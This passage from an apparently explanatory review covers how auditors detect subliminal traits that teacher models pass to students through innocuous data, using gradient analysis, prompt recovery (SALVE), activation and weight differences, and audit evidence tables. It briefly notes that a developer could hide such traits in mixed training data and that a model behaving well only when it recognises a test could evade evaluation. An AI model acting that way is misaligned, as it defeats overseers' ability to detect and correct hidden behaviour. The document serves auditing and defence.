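The overlap between this average and $v$ is $v^\top Fv$, which is the average of a square, so it cannot be negative. The average matches $v$ only partially because $F$ stretches some directions more than others. For text the original model wrote without steering, the average gradient is zero.

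The correlation was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. The gradients showed no sign of the animal in either model when the teacher had a system prompt instead of a steering vector, which may be because no single vector captures a prompt's effect. Hadley and Gultepe also already had the steering vectors to compare with, and they say they would have been unlikely to identify the traits without them.

### Recovering the teacher's prompt

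*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* looks for a system prompt that would explain the data. If a teacher wrote its answers $y$ to requests $x$ under the prompt $s^*$, the average loss of the same model under any prompt $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y\mid x,s)\right]=H+\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\right)\right]$$

$H$ does not depend on $s$, and the divergence is zero when $s$ is the teacher's prompt. Therefore, no other prompt can fit the data better on average, even if the data seem unrelated to the teacher's prompt.

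Finding the prompt is difficult because there are too many possible texts to try. The method, SALVE, starts by training a "soft prompt", a set of 128 vectors that take the place of the system prompt's words. The model's weights stay fixed. SALVE then has the model write out its system prompt. It builds the answer sentence by sentence, and at each step keeps the versions that best fit a sample of the data.

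SALVE recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. An earlier method that, like SALVE, asks the model to put a soft prompt into words succeeded in 17, while seven methods that search for the prompt in other ways never did. The average loss was 0.516 under Qwen's default prompt, 0.437 under SALVE's prompts and 0.410 under the true prompts, so SALVE closed about three-quarters of the gap between the default and true prompts.

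An auditor who already suspects a trait can skip the search and compare the losses with and without a prompt that matches it. This should be far more sensitive than counting digits. If the losses are averages per token, the true prompt improves the fit by 0.106 per token, while knowing that one digit's frequency is 10.5% instead of 10.0% improves it by only about 0.00014 per digit. With the right model and prompt, a few lists could be enough to detect the trait.

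SALVE also worked on preference data. The researchers used a small model, OLMo-2-1B, to select 25,000 pairs of answers that favoured either flattery or misalignment, then searched for prompts with that model and four unrelated ones. For almost every model, at least one of three searches found a prompt from which an AI auditor could usually predict the trait. Randomly chosen pairs almost always led to generic prompts.

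The recovered prompts can contain invented details. One prompt that told the model to compliment people also described it as judgemental about carbohydrates. An auditor would therefore need to confirm a suspected trait another way. All of the test data except the random controls was also built to contain a hidden effect, so nobody knows how often SALVE would report a trait in ordinary training data that has none.

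### Comparing a model before and after training

If a model has already trained on the data, an auditor can look for the trait in how the model changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in their activations over the first few tokens. The paper then translated this difference into words and used it as a steering vector.

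One of the 33 fine-tuned models was a Qwen2.5-7B student that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number lists. The ten best matches for its activation difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered with this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the student started writing about cat coffee.

An AI agent received these activation results and tried to work out what each model had been trained for. It recognised one model's love of cats without sending that model any messages. Across all 33 models, an agent that could also send five messages found the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. The best agent without the activation results succeeded in 39%, even with 50 messages.

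The method might work less well in practice. The traces came from training on a single narrow subject, and ordinary chat training left few or none. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, their agents could no longer identify the subject. They tested this on models trained to believe false facts, but a developer who includes number lists as a small part of a larger training set might hide a subliminal trait in the same way.

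Hadley and Gultepe also had less success with a related comparison. The words that best matched the change were nearly all about the right animal for students of steered teachers, but included "loneliness", "infants" and "Question" for students of prompted teachers. The two groups used different models, texts and ways of translating activations into words, so it is unclear which of these explains the difference.

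Egan and colleagues compare weights instead of activations. To identify an unknown trait, they subtract the weight change along its estimated direction several times and observe how the model behaves. Subtracting it once removes the model's preference for an animal. Subtracting it about five to eight times makes the model mention that animal even in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. Larger multiples produce nonsense.

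It is odd that the animal returns, because subtracting more than once pushes the model in the opposite direction from the original training. Whatever the reason, an auditor gets something readable without having to ask about any particular trait. Egan and colleagues describe the method as a way to screen for traits, not to certify that none exists. They tested it only on animal preferences in one model, and each teacher's prompt stayed the same across all of its data.

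### Three claims an audit can make

An audit report could make three different claims about the same data, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The content looks harmless | People or AI judges find no visible sign of a problem in a large sample | Signals with no readable meaning |
| The content matches a reference distribution | A clean set from the same source, a list of the statistics compared, and enough data to detect a stated difference | Patterns that nobody measured |
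| A named model stays unchanged after training on the content | Several training runs, a control trained on clean data, and tests of many behaviours | Other models, other training methods and untested behaviours |

Cloud and colleagues' number lists look harmless, yet training on them changes a student's behaviour. Data can also differ from a reference in ways that don't affect a student's behaviour, such as using a new date format.

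The most direct way to check whether data change a model is to train the model on them, but the result applies only to that model. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), number lists from prompted teachers passed on a clear bias in only one of four models, so an auditor who tested one of the other three would have missed it. SALVE recovered the trait even from lists that had barely affected Llama students, so a failed transfer does not show that the data are clean.

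The result also depends on what the auditor tests. If a student never names the owl in 1,000 independent answers, the true rate at which it names the owl on those questions is very likely below 0.3%. But a different system prompt might bring the preference out, or a different trait might have passed to the student instead. Egan and colleagues found that news summaries passed on a preference for whales almost completely but did not pass on one for giraffes.

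Student models can change in ways an auditor would not expect. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Qwen students trained on data from a teacher that preferred one politician also became less reluctant to discuss politicians in general. An auditor who counted only how often the students named the preferred politician would miss this. Cloud and colleagues add that a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass on its tendencies without its students failing any evaluation. They recommend evaluations that go beyond behaviour.

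For images, an auditor can often run an existing model that reads the hidden signal instead of training one. Running a classifier on a picture immediately shows whether the classifier mislabels it, and running CycleGAN's second generator on a map shows whether the map contains a hidden photograph. The auditor needs the right model, though, because another generator might recover nothing from the same map.

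Records of how the content was generated make several of these tests possible. A useful record would identify the exact model version, the system prompt, the requests, the sampling settings and any filters. An auditor can then generate a clean reference set under the same conditions. The auditor also knows which model to use when searching for a hidden prompt, which data sets share a teacher, and which students are related closely enough to the teacher to be at particular risk.

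Without a record of how two sets of lists were generated, a difference between them might mean only that different models wrote them. A watermark could identify the model that generated an image, but it would not normally reveal the prompt or any later fine-tuning.

A model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for such records because it can leave out whatever influenced the output. Even a complete record, which would clearly show a system prompt about loving owls, would miss a trait that a teacher model acquired by accident during training, because its developers would not have known about it.
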